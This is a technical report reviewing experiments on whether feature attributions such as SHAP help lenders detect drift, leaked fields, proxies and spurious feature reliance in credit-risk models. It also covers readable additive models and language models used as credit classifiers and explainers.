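For a more realistic test, Mougan and colleagues trained models on 2014 US census records from California and computed attributions for 2018 records from every state and Puerto Rico. Different models predicted whether someone commuted for more than 20 minutes, had a job, earned over $50,000, or had lived at the same address a year earlier. For comparison, the researchers also ran the detector on 2014 California records not used for training.

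For the commuting model, California in 2018 was closest to this baseline. Puerto Rico was furthest from it, mainly because of the attributions for citizenship. For the employment model, the detector's AUC stayed below 0.60 for every state except Puerto Rico. For the income model, the largest shift was in Kansas, and the features responsible included place of birth, race and weekly working hours.

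The difference between Puerto Rico and Kansas is the most useful result here. Comparing the census records alone would make each state's distance from California about the same whatever the model predicted. The detector ranked the states differently for different models because it weights each change by its effect on the model's predictions.

But the researchers did not report whether the models made more mistakes in the places with the largest shifts, so these tests, too, only evaluate the detection of shifts. They also set no alarm threshold, so there is no false-alarm rate to report. A lender using the detector would have to choose a threshold and work out how many alarms to expect in an ordinary year.

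### False alarms in simpler monitors

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted false alarms directly for several monitors that do not use attributions. He took about 30,000 records with 14 features from a standard data set on income and drew a random batch from them every day for 30 simulated days. Nothing ever changed, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm over five runs:

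| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | KS test | Classifier on raw features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With ten groups and no real change, the PSI of a single feature averages about 9 divided by the number of records. For 50 records that is 0.18, which is close to the alarm threshold. With 14 features, at least one will nearly always cross it. A lender that receives only a few dozen applications a day should therefore calculate its PSI weekly or monthly.

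The figures for the KS test look too good. If the 14 features were independent and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one test would go off on about half of all days. Singh also lists identical counts with and without a correction for multiple tests, although he writes that the correction reduced false alarms substantially.

The classifier in the last column works like the explanation shift detector, except that it uses raw features instead of attributions and raises an alarm when its AUC reaches 0.6. It raised few false alarms but missed much of the drift. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the classifier raised an alarm on at most 46% of the days with drift, compared with up to 90% for the KS test. Singh did not test a monitor based on attributions. Like Mougan's results, his detection rates are for shifts, not lost accuracy.

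*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that one small group can dominate the PSI, a problem that large batches do not solve. For example, a group that grows from 0.1% to 3.5% of applicants adds 0.12 on its own, enough to cross the first conventional threshold even if the other applicants are the same as before. The paper proposes replacing fixed thresholds by turning the PSI into a statistical test with known error rates.

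A monitor based on attributions may instead raise too few alarms, especially if the analyst reduces the attributions to a feature ranking. In *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk study, the ranking hardly changed between two years even though the PSI for credit utilisation reached 0.33.

### Attributing an expected loss of accuracy

After an alarm, the lender must still work out whether the change does any harm. Decker and colleagues developed a method for this, which starts by pairing new cases with old ones so that the total distance between paired records is as small as possible. They then assume that each new case will have the same outcome as its partner.

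In the earlier example, a borrower owes $900 and her recorded utilisation jumps from 30% to 90% because her bank does not report her credit limit. Suppose the method pairs her with an old applicant who had 30% utilisation and no missed payments, and who repaid. The two-feature scorecard gives her a default risk of 10.0% at 90% utilisation and 3.2% at 30%. If she repays, the squared error rises from 0.001 to 0.010, and the method attributes the whole increase to utilisation. When several features have changed, the method switches them from old to new values in every possible order and averages each feature's effect, as in the Shapley formula.

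The estimate's weakness is that it relies on the borrowed outcome. If her utilisation had really tripled, the calculation would be the same, but she might no longer be likely to repay. Decker and colleagues prove that the estimated error is within 2ε of the true error if the shift changes each case's outcome probabilities by no more than ε. A recession that raises a group's default risk from 8% to 16% makes ε equal to 0.08, so the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.16. The average squared error of the one-feature lending model was only about 0.05 to begin with, so this guarantee would not help the lender.

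They also offer a variant that needs no borrowed outcomes. It attributes the change in the uncertainty of the model's predictions, assuming that a less certain model is probably less accurate.

To test an attribution of this kind, the researchers needed to know how much damage each feature had actually done. They added fog, speckles and other faults to four sets of images, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They then restored random groups of pixels to their original values and measured how much of the model's accuracy returned. Their measure, shift-faithfulness, is the correlation between this recovery and the total attribution the method had given to the restored pixels.

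The main method scored between 0.25 and 0.82 across eight kinds of fault. Plain monitoring of attribution changes, which compares each new case's ordinary SHAP values with its partner's, scored between −0.01 and 0.32 and was usually close to zero. A large change in a pixel's attribution was therefore a poor guide to whether that pixel had caused the error. The researchers also trained a model on recordings of only men speaking digits and tested it on groups with increasing shares of women. As the share of women grew, the new methods assigned more of the harm to the pitch ranges that distinguish men from women, but changes in plain attributions did not follow this pattern.

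The results were much weaker on tabular data, which is the kind lenders use. The researchers took four tabular data sets, one from bank marketing, and trained a boosted-tree model and a small neural network on each. They deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average, as a lender might do after a partial data failure. Then they correlated that column's attribution with the actual change in error across 500 test cases.

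For boosted trees, which lenders use most, the main method's correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and those of plain attribution changes ranged from −0.07 to 0.06. With 500 cases, chance often produces correlations between −0.09 and 0.09, so most of these values are hard to distinguish from zero. The uncertainty variant reached 0.31 on one data set. Decker and colleagues describe both of their methods as consistently superior, but on the bank marketing data the uncertainty variant did worse than plain attribution changes for both types of model.

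These experiments come closer to a lender's needs than those on explanation shift because they compare attributions with actual losses of accuracy. They test whether a method can locate the source of the loss after a known fault. They don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm, since every table in the test had a damaged column.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

A lender that mainly wants to know whether its model has become less accurate could try to estimate the accuracy directly. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) divides methods for this into four families. One uses the model's confidence in its predictions, as Garg and colleagues did, and another uses the agreement between several models. A third uses earlier shifts to learn how distances between data sets relate to lost accuracy, which requires outcomes from those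 shifts. The fourth adds a second prediction task with outcomes that arrive sooner, which in lending could be early missed payments.

Another approach is to reweight old cases, whose outcomes are known, until they resemble the new ones. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, a study from JPMorgan's AI research group, divide each feature and the model's own prediction into ten groups. They then look for weights that give the old cases the same share in every group as the new ones. Many sets of weights would do this, so they choose the set that stays closest to equal weights:

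$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\xi \cdot \Phi(x_j)}}$$

Here $\Phi(x_i)$ records which groups old case $i$ belongs to, and the method adjusts the numbers in $\xi$ until the shares match. The weighted average error on the old cases then estimates the model's error on the new ones.

To test this, the researchers created 292 shifts in three data sets, one of which contained home-equity credit applications. In each they split the data by one feature, for example at its median, and trained the model mostly on one side. They counted a shift as harmful if the model's error was higher on the new data. The methods had to identify the harmful shifts without seeing the new outcomes:

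| Method | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic Projection Alignment | 76.5% | 5.6% |
| Earlier method, grouped features | 79.1% | 17.8% |
| Earlier method, continuous features | 69.6% | 10.0% |
| Reweighting with an old-or-new classifier | 75.7% | 17.1% |
| Matching the average of each feature | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The earlier method comes from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022). Like Mougan's detector, the classifier in the fourth row learns to distinguish old cases from new ones, but it uses their raw features instead of their attributions, and its output is used to weight the old cases.

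False alarms matter a great deal if most shifts are harmless. If 10 out of 100 shifts did harm, Entropic Projection Alignment would raise about 13 alarms, 8 of them real. The classifier would raise about 23, including the same 8 real ones. Both would miss about two harmful shifts.

Unlike the tests of explanation shift, this experiment measured how well worse performance was detected. But splitting the data by one feature mostly changes which people are in each part, so the relationship between features and outcomes stays much the same. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the old and new populations are too different for one model to predict both well. Their method would also miss a recession that doubled everyone's risk, because the weights change the mix of old cases but not their outcomes.

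The researchers also tested census income models across states and years, where the relationship can change too. Their method detected 97.8% of the harmful shifts with no false alarms, but every shift in that test was harmful, so no false alarm was possible and a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The accuracy of the method's estimates is better evidence. Where the error had risen by 0.24 to 0.34, its estimates were off by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for competing methods.

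Reweighting can also identify the source of a shift by testing which small set of features accounts for it. In one band of the 292 shifts, Amoukou and colleagues found the right feature 71% of the time, compared with 60% and 29% for the two versions of the earlier method. So a lender does not need SHAP to find out which features have moved. Amoukou and colleagues did not include an attribution-based monitor in their comparison, so it is unclear whether one would have detected more of the harmful shifts.

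In their experiments, when both features and outcomes shifted, extra training on new cases with known outcomes improved the model's performance by 37% to 50%, compared with 6% to 18% for extra training on the reweighted old cases.

### Monitoring with loss attributions

The first method for monitoring a model through its attributions uses outcomes. Lundberg and colleagues studied a model that predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room, to help hospitals plan their schedules. Their data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained boosted trees on the first year of data and used the next three years to simulate the model in use.

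They then computed loss attributions for every procedure and plotted each feature's values over time. A value below zero means the feature reduced the model's error. The fast algorithm for tree models does not work for attributing a model's error, so they used a second algorithm that compares each procedure with 200 reference cases.

The researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms, numbers 6 and 13, in the last third of the records to imitate a programming mistake. The usual monitor, the model's average error over about 1,000 neighbouring procedures, did not reveal the swap because the two rooms handled only a small share of all operations. But the loss attribution for room 6 jumped from negative to positive when the labels were swapped.

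The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. Soon after the training year, the error due to the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply for a short time. The researchers checked with the hospital and found that a broken link in its records system had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. The second problem developed slowly. A feature marking a heart operation called atrial fibrillation ablation at first made the predictions more accurate, but by the end of the period it made them less accurate. New catheters and specialised staff had made the operation much quicker, while the model still predicted the earlier, longer times.

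The heart operation case is a real relationship shift, which ordinary attributions cannot reveal without outcomes. Loss attributions revealed it and identified the feature concerned. The hospital study is therefore the strongest evidence in these experiments that attributions can help find the cause of worse predictions.

This is still a demonstration on past data with a handful of selected plots. Lundberg and colleagues did not report how many other features also seemed to change, or how many of those changes were false alarms. An analyst who tested all 2,185 features at the usual 5% level could expect about 109 false alarms each time. Overall average error is also a weak baseline. A table of average errors for each room and type of operation might have revealed the swapped labels and the quicker heart operation without Shapley values.

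The hospital also learned the length of each operation on the same day. A lender using the same plots would have the usual wait to find out whether borrowers repaid. It could detect a fault like the missing anaesthesia data much earlier by counting the blank fields in each day's applications.

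## Experiments on finding unexpected reliance on a feature

Drift monitors detect changes, so they cannot detect that a model has relied on the wrong feature since it was deployed. To find such a feature, an analyst usually ranks the features by average absolute attribution and checks whether any near the top should not be there. How well this works depends on how the wrong feature got into the model.

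### Leaks, blanks, proxies and changed meanings

A leaked field, such as a note from collections staff, usually ranks at the top by importance because few legitimate features predict default as well. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of tabular data from water-quality sensors, applied SHAP to a classifier that had looked accurate. The columns that defined the labels, together with altered copies of them, accounted for 99.7% of the total importance.

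An analyst can still miss a leak if she explains the wrong cases. Suppose staff filled in a collections field for 15% of past borrowers, and a filled field adds 3 to the log-odds. Among past borrowers, the field's average absolute attribution is about 0.77, enough to put it near the top of the feature ranking. But the field is blank for every new applicant, so if she explains only new applicants and also uses them as the reference, its attributions are all zero and the ranking doesn't show the leak.

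Some leaks don't involve a particular column. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of leakage in tabular data and finds that test scores rise most when developers use outcomes or test cases directly to build the model. If the same loans appear in both the training and test data, the test AUC will be too high, but the feature ranking can look normal.

A model can also rely on whether a value is missing. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained three models on LendingClub loans with 87 features. A flag for missing employment length ranked seventh in one model and ninth in the other two. The missing value may mean that the applicant has no job, or only that an older form did not include the question. The lender would have to find out which, because a new form could suddenly change what a missing value means.

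Missing values are harder to spot when the lender codes them as zeros in an ordinary column. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a model that the software company Intuit uses for small-business loans. One feature was zero or almost zero for 84.7% of loans, mostly because the information was missing, and only 7% of those loans went bad. The rate was 62% for values just above that and fell steadily to 17% for the highest values.

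Intuit required that, as each feature increased, the predicted risk either only rose or only fell. Because the group at zero was so large and safe, a model under that rule may learn that higher values are riskier, even though they are safer among businesses whose information is available. The feature's high rank would be correct, but a declined business could get a reason code with the direction reversed. To notice this, the analyst has to plot the attributions against the feature's values. Wang and colleagues suggest a separate feature for missing information.

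Proxies are even harder to detect, because a ranking lists only the features that the model uses. Living in New York State ranked tenth in all three of Schwartz's models. The ranking does not show whether this reflects the state's economy, its laws, or the ethnicity of its residents. The lender needs separate data on ethnicity to test whether the state is a proxy for it.

An explanation can also suggest that a model relies on a feature it doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, included race as a feature, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

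Finally, a feature can keep its name while its meaning changes upstream. Intuit's features come from bank transactions that another machine-learning system sorts into categories with about 80% accuracy. If an update to that system started counting refunds as income, the income feature could keep its usual place in the ranking. Comparing the feature's attributions before and after the update would be more likely to reveal the change.

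### Faults planted in image models

The main experiment on this problem used images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a signal to all the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background as the signal.

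They then checked whether the models had learned the shortcut. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes switched its prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers tested four attribution methods that mark the important pixels in an image, though not SHAP. They also tested a method that measures a model's dependence on a concept chosen by the user, and one that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. They scored the attribution maps for similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range over the four attribution methods for the hospital tag:

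| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, image with tag: match between the map and the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model, image with tag: match between the map and the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Image without tag: match between the faulty and normal models' maps | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

If an analyst already suspected the tag and examined images that contained it, the maps of a faulty model would mostly highlight it. But the maps of normal models highlighted it too. For the dog images, the match was almost as close when the model ignored the tag as when it relied on it, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence of a fault.

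The last row covers an analyst who does not suspect the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail in this case. Their scores are less clear, because three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for faulty and normal models on the X-rays. The conclusion still holds because in practice the analyst has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

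The concept method could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes, but only if the analyst thought to test for that concept. Even when the analyst tested for the blurred background, the method had difficulty detecting reliance on it. A user study with 200 participants also cast doubt on the methods. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argued that some types may detect unknown faults.

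Credit data are easier to analyse than images in some ways. Every input has a name, and an analyst can read through a list of 87 names. The version of SHAP that ignores correlations also gives exactly zero to a feature the model does not use, which rules out the kind of false alarm that the tags caused. But explanations of cases without the fault are just as useless for tabular data, as the collections field shows, and someone still has to recognise that an innocent-looking name is a problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so many detection methods leave this judgement to experts.

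Later tests on tabular data have mostly used faults the researchers already knew about. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) added two features to housing data. One was a noisy copy of the outcome, and the other tracked the outcome in the training data but was random in the validation data. The paper's explanation method produced a distinctive pattern for each. However, the model's severe overfitting would have exposed the second feature without an explanation method.

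*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closer to the problem of finding a fault that no one has named in advance, because it scores every column in a set of linked tables without being told which ones leak. Each score combines a column's average attribution with the average over its strongest 10% of occurrences, so a column that matters in only a few rows can still score highly. The researchers treat a high score as a reason to remove the column and measure performance again, not as proof of a leak.

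### How correlated features share credit

Reading through the names fails when the model relies on something that no single column records. Suppose a lender adds six closely related features about applicants' phones, such as price and age of the handset. All features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and follow a normal distribution, and each pair of phone features has a correlation of 0.9. The model is a plain sum:

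| Feature | Weight | Average absolute attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2 |
| Recent enquiries | 0.5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Each phone feature | 0.3 | 0.24 | 4 to 9 |
| All six phone features together | | 1.38 | |

No phone feature ranks in the top three, but the six together affect predictions more than anything else. If they are a proxy for the applicant's age, the model relies mainly on that proxy, and an analyst who investigates only the top three features will miss this. Removing one phone feature and retraining would not help much either, because the other five contain nearly the same information.

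A similar pattern appears in real loans. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained a boosted-tree model on LendingClub data that included the lender's risk grade, from A to G, and its finer sub-grade, from A1 to G5. The sub-grade had the highest average attribution, 0.062, while the grade had 0.013. A higher interest rate even appeared to make repayment more likely. Schwartz and colleagues warn that SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one. This may have happened here, because riskier sub-grades usually carry higher rates.

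The remedy is to treat related features as a group. The analyst adds up their attributions for each applicant before taking absolute values and averaging across applicants. If the sub-grade gets +0.9 and the interest rate −0.4, the pair contributed 0.5, but taking absolute values first would give 1.3.

When a model simply adds up its features' effects, this gives the group's exact share. When features interact, the total can depend on how the lender recorded them. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) uses a model with three features: short delays (payments under three months late), long delays (payments over three months late), and income. It sets extreme values, so that either long delays or income alone takes the predicted probability from almost 0 to almost 1. The applicant in the example has no short delays, so her long delays and her income each get half the attribution.

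Now suppose the lender records the total number of late payments instead of the number of short ones. The model's predictions are the same, but three features can each raise the probability to 1, so each gets a third. The combined share of late payments has risen from a half to two thirds because of bookkeeping. The group version of the Shapley value avoids this by adding the late-payment features 1 and 2 as a single unit, either before or after income, feature 3:

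$$\phi_{\{1,2\}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{3\})\bigr]$$

This value is one half under both ways of recording. If the analyst also wants a number for each feature, *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value, which first divides the credit among the groups and then divides each group's share among its features.

The analyst has to choose the groups before she calculates anything. She can group features by topic or by high correlation, and neither method requires her to suspect a particular feature. The result would show that the phone features matter a great deal, but to find out whether they stand in for age, she would have to check how well they predict it.

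All of this assumes that the developer is not trying to deceive anyone. *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a textbook chapter on credit scoring, notes that a developer can build a model whose explanations hide a feature it uses.

### Models that people can read directly

A lender can avoid much of this detective work by choosing a model whose structure is visible. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

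$$\text{log-odds of default} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M)$$

With an additive model, the analyst can plot each feature's curve and see exactly what the model does with that feature. In an additive version of Intuit's model, the low predicted risk at zero would appear as a sudden dip at the start of the curve. Another safeguard is a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature rises and the others stay fixed.

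Rudin argues that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. She writes that an explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. The analyst also has to troubleshoot both the explanation and the model. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tables with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Correcting data errors that the team found by interpreting its models brought significant improvements.

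Her first argument applies best to explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one. SHAP values add up exactly to the prediction minus the average prediction, so they are not wrong in that sense, but they leave out most of what the model does.

*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) argues that giving up accuracy for simplicity leads to more defaults or higher reserves, and that existing tools can make complex models auditable. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. In its consumer lending data, complex models under targeted explanation tools gave better results for both the lender and the regulator than simple, transparent models. But it also finds that tools designed to explain a model's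 average behaviour are generally inefficient, which counts against relying on a standard SHAP ranking. Targeted tools have to be aimed at a particular fault, so they help most with faults that someone already suspects.

The accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model depends on which one it chooses. For logistic regression, the loss can be substantial. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 AUC points (hundredths of AUC). The textbook chapter puts the usual loss from readable models at 1 to 3 points. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the pre-trained model TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 default data sets.

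Additive models have done better. Schwartz and colleagues trained models on LendingClub loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The AUC was 0.674 for an additive model, 0.669 for boosted trees and 0.665 for logistic regression. They had not tuned the models extensively, so the order might change, but using the additive model lost little or no accuracy. It also did about as well with only ten features as with all of them, and a reviewer can properly study ten curves, one for each feature.

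Monotonic constraints, too, often reduce predictive performance only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared boosted trees with and without them on five credit data sets. On the two largest, the constraints reduced the AUC by 0.2% or less. The largest reduction was 2.9%, on data about Polish companies, where he had constrained 41 of 64 features and calibration also got worse. At Intuit, the constraints raised the AUC by about 3%, perhaps because they made the model less sensitive to noise.

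Koklev also imposed the constraints in the wrong direction, which raised the average loss of AUC for one type of boosted tree from 0.9% to 8.6%. So if a constraint that experts consider obvious greatly reduces AUC, the lender has reason to check whether a data error or a missing-value code has reversed the feature's direction.

Using a monotonic or additive model does not by itself remove unexpected reliance on a feature. A leaked collections field would satisfy a monotonic constraint because it raises the predicted risk, as expected. In an additive model, six phone features would each have a shallow curve, as easy to overlook as the feature's SHAP value.

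Readable models can also mislead. Schwartz and colleagues added interactions between pairs of features and were troubled by a plot in which small loans to people with high incomes looked riskier than large loans to people with low incomes. The plot shows only the interaction, which the model adds to the separate effects of loan size and income, so the full model may not have predicted this. The interactions improved performance by at most 0.4%, so leaving them out is reasonable.

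### Language models and raw transactions

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues used three small open language models from 2024 to predict default on LendingClub loans. They put each applicant's features into a written prompt and asked for the probability of repayment, without training the models on any loans. The models' AUCs were 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the boosted trees. SHAP can be applied to language models because it needs only inputs and outputs, but it took about 440 model calls per applicant, so the researchers explained only 250 loans. All three language models relied most on the lender's grade, which came last among the ten features listed for the boosted trees.

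A language model can also explain itself in words. In a second study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the answers with the direction of the SHAP values. Over three financial tasks, the answers agreed with SHAP for 25% to 50% of features on average, compared with the third expected from random guessing. When the prompt also asked for a reason, agreement was 29% to 57%.

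These figures may understate what the models can do. They come from 12 to 20 features per task, and the question was ambiguous, because a feature can have a "positive impact" on a task simply by being useful. The prompt also named a feature without showing any applicant, so it tested how the models describe features in general rather than how they explain a particular prediction.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports better results for language models in general. It tested whether reading one model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's behaviour in similar cases. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, argues that a model has no special access to its own workings when it writes an explanation, and that the usual tests of faithfulness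 rest on assumptions that don't hold for language models.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) asked language models to rank the features of a separate credit model. Without access to the real attributions, the language models produced rankings that only partly matched them. The paper warns that language models may pick plausible credit factors whether or not the credit model uses them. An explanation made this way would leave out an unexpected feature even if the credit model relied on it. The paper recommends using language models only to put real attributions into words. The resulting text still needs checking because, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues, a fluent explanation with no basis in the attributions can be more persuasive than the correct one.

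Models that read raw transactions raise the same difficulty as the X-rays. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), from the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, describes a model that reads a customer's transactions in order, including their text, and condenses them into a list of numbers. *CADENCE* (2026) describes another such model, PRAGMA, trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million people and adapted to credit scoring. The numbers these models produce have no names, so a SHAP ranking of them would mean nothing to a reviewer. A payment to a clinic or a place of worship could reveal a protected trait without appearing in a list of features.

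A model's prediction can be attributed to individual transactions, but the tests so far have been on fraud and money laundering. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) examined four types of card-fraud model. Deleting the ten columns with the highest attributions changed the predictions far more than deleting ten at random, so the attributions reflected the models' behaviour. The features with the highest attributions were also fairly stable when the researchers retrained the models, though less so for a transformer, the type of model Nubank uses, than for boosted trees. But the attributions covered only the current transaction, and a credit model has to use months of history.

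*TRACK* (2026), a model for detecting money laundering, can divide an account's score exactly among its transactions. Many transactions get zero because the model uses only the strongest transaction for each of its internal numbers, so the paper uses a separate score to rank transactions for human review. It also cautions that the exact attributions describe the model's calculation, not a reason an investigator has confirmed.

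## An independent test of diagnostic tools on US credit bureau data

Most of the experiments so far used images, hospital records or public loan files, and the researchers usually tested their own methods. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested other people's tools, including some that vendors sell to lenders, on the credit files of real US applicants. FinRegLab ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, who also co-wrote *Unpacking the Black Box*. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded it.

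One part of the study deals with model risk, the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a wrong or misused model. The researchers applied credit models to data from a different period and examined whether the tools could explain the change in the models' behaviour. This experiment is the closest in the study to the situation of a lender whose model has started to go wrong.

### Data, models and tools

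A national credit bureau supplied records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of 50 million people, with a snapshot every May and November. The researchers selected about 650,000 of these people who had applied for a new credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and used roughly half to train the models and half to test them. A borrower counted as a defaulter if, within 24 months, they had a severe delinquency or charge-off on any credit card, or a bankruptcy. By this broad definition, 15% of the people in the test data with known outcomes defaulted.

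Each applicant had 652 features, including flags for missing and extreme values. The researchers left out credit scores, location and income. They built four models:

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |

The study calls the first two models simple and the other two complex, but a logistic regression with 44 features is probably more complex than the scorecards many lenders used before machine learning.

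Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Their first task was to list the ten features that mattered most to each model and the direction in which each moved the predicted risk. One company submitted two sets of lists, and the research team added three more using free software. Six of these eleven approaches averaged SHAP values over many applicants, and three used permutation importance. Another averaged LIME explanations, and the last averaged counterfactual explanations, which show changes to an application that would reverse the decision.

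In the six SHAP approaches, companies chose different versions of the algorithm and different samples of applicants, and some considered only features whose effect always ran in one direction. One common version ignores correlations between features, so it can combine one person's debt with another person's debt-to-income ratio.

### Whether the listed features mattered

The researchers tested each list by changing all ten features in the direction that should lower the predicted risk, and measuring how far the prediction fell. They moved each numerical feature by one standard deviation, within the range seen in the data, and flipped each yes-or-no feature. Suppose the standard deviation of utilisation is 30 percentage points. On the two-feature scorecard, moving an applicant with no missed payments from 60% to 30% utilisation would cut her predicted risk from 5.7% to 3.2%. Changing a feature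 that the model ignores would not change the prediction.

They compared the results with two benchmarks. The first used ten randomly chosen features, with results averaged over 100 draws. The second replaced each listed feature with the unlisted feature most closely correlated with it. The second is usually harder to beat, because a feature closely correlated with an important one often matters too.

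Of the 16 SHAP lists for the logistic regression, the larger neural network and the boosted trees, 14 beat both benchmarks. The other two were among the six lists for the boosted trees. Permutation importance did well on the logistic regression, but only one of its three lists did well on each complex model. The LIME and counterfactual lists did worse than random features on the logistic regression, but one of the two did well on the boosted trees.

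Even the successful lists moved the complex models' predictions much less than those of the logistic regression. A model with 652 features uses information spread across many of them, so a correct list of ten features can still describe only a small part of what the model does.

A correct list can also fail this test. If risk is high at both very low and very high utilisation, lowering utilisation will raise the predicted risk for some applicants. If a tool lists three of the six equally weighted phone features from the earlier example, the benchmark will do just as well with the other three. Changing ten features at once can also produce an applicant unlike any real person. The researchers tried to correct for this by finding the most similar real applicant, but the matches were too poor to use.

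Passing the test is not conclusive either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests of whether an explanation reflects a model's behaviour can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the listed features are enough to reproduce the prediction, and another whether removing them changes it. Suppose an applicant has two serious delinquencies, either of which alone would give her a high predicted risk. A list that names only one of them passes the first test but fails the second.

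The perturbation test is similar to the second of these. It also suits SHAP, which measures changes in predictions, better than permutation importance, which measures changes in error, so part of SHAP's lead may come from the choice of test.

The study also examined explanations for 3,000 declined applicants, each listing four features. On the complex models, changing the features SHAP listed again consistently beat changing random ones, while changing those LIME listed did so only about half the time and often raised the predicted risk. Even with the best list, changing the four features moved only 15% of the applicants over the approval threshold.

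SHAP did better here than in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, perhaps because the changes were larger. A change of one standard deviation can move a declined applicant well away from her original values and much of the way towards the average, which SHAP uses for comparison.

### Agreement between tools

If two tools give a lender different lists for the same model, at least one list is incomplete. The researchers counted how many of the ten features each pair of lists had in common, first as individual features and then after grouping them by type of information (such as credit limits or severe delinquency), by loan product, and by both together. The last column of the table, calculated for this report as a comparison, shows the approximate overlap between two random lists for a complex model if all groups were the same size.

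| Grouping | Simple models | Complex models | SHAP lists only, complex models | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 14 types of information | 8.2 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
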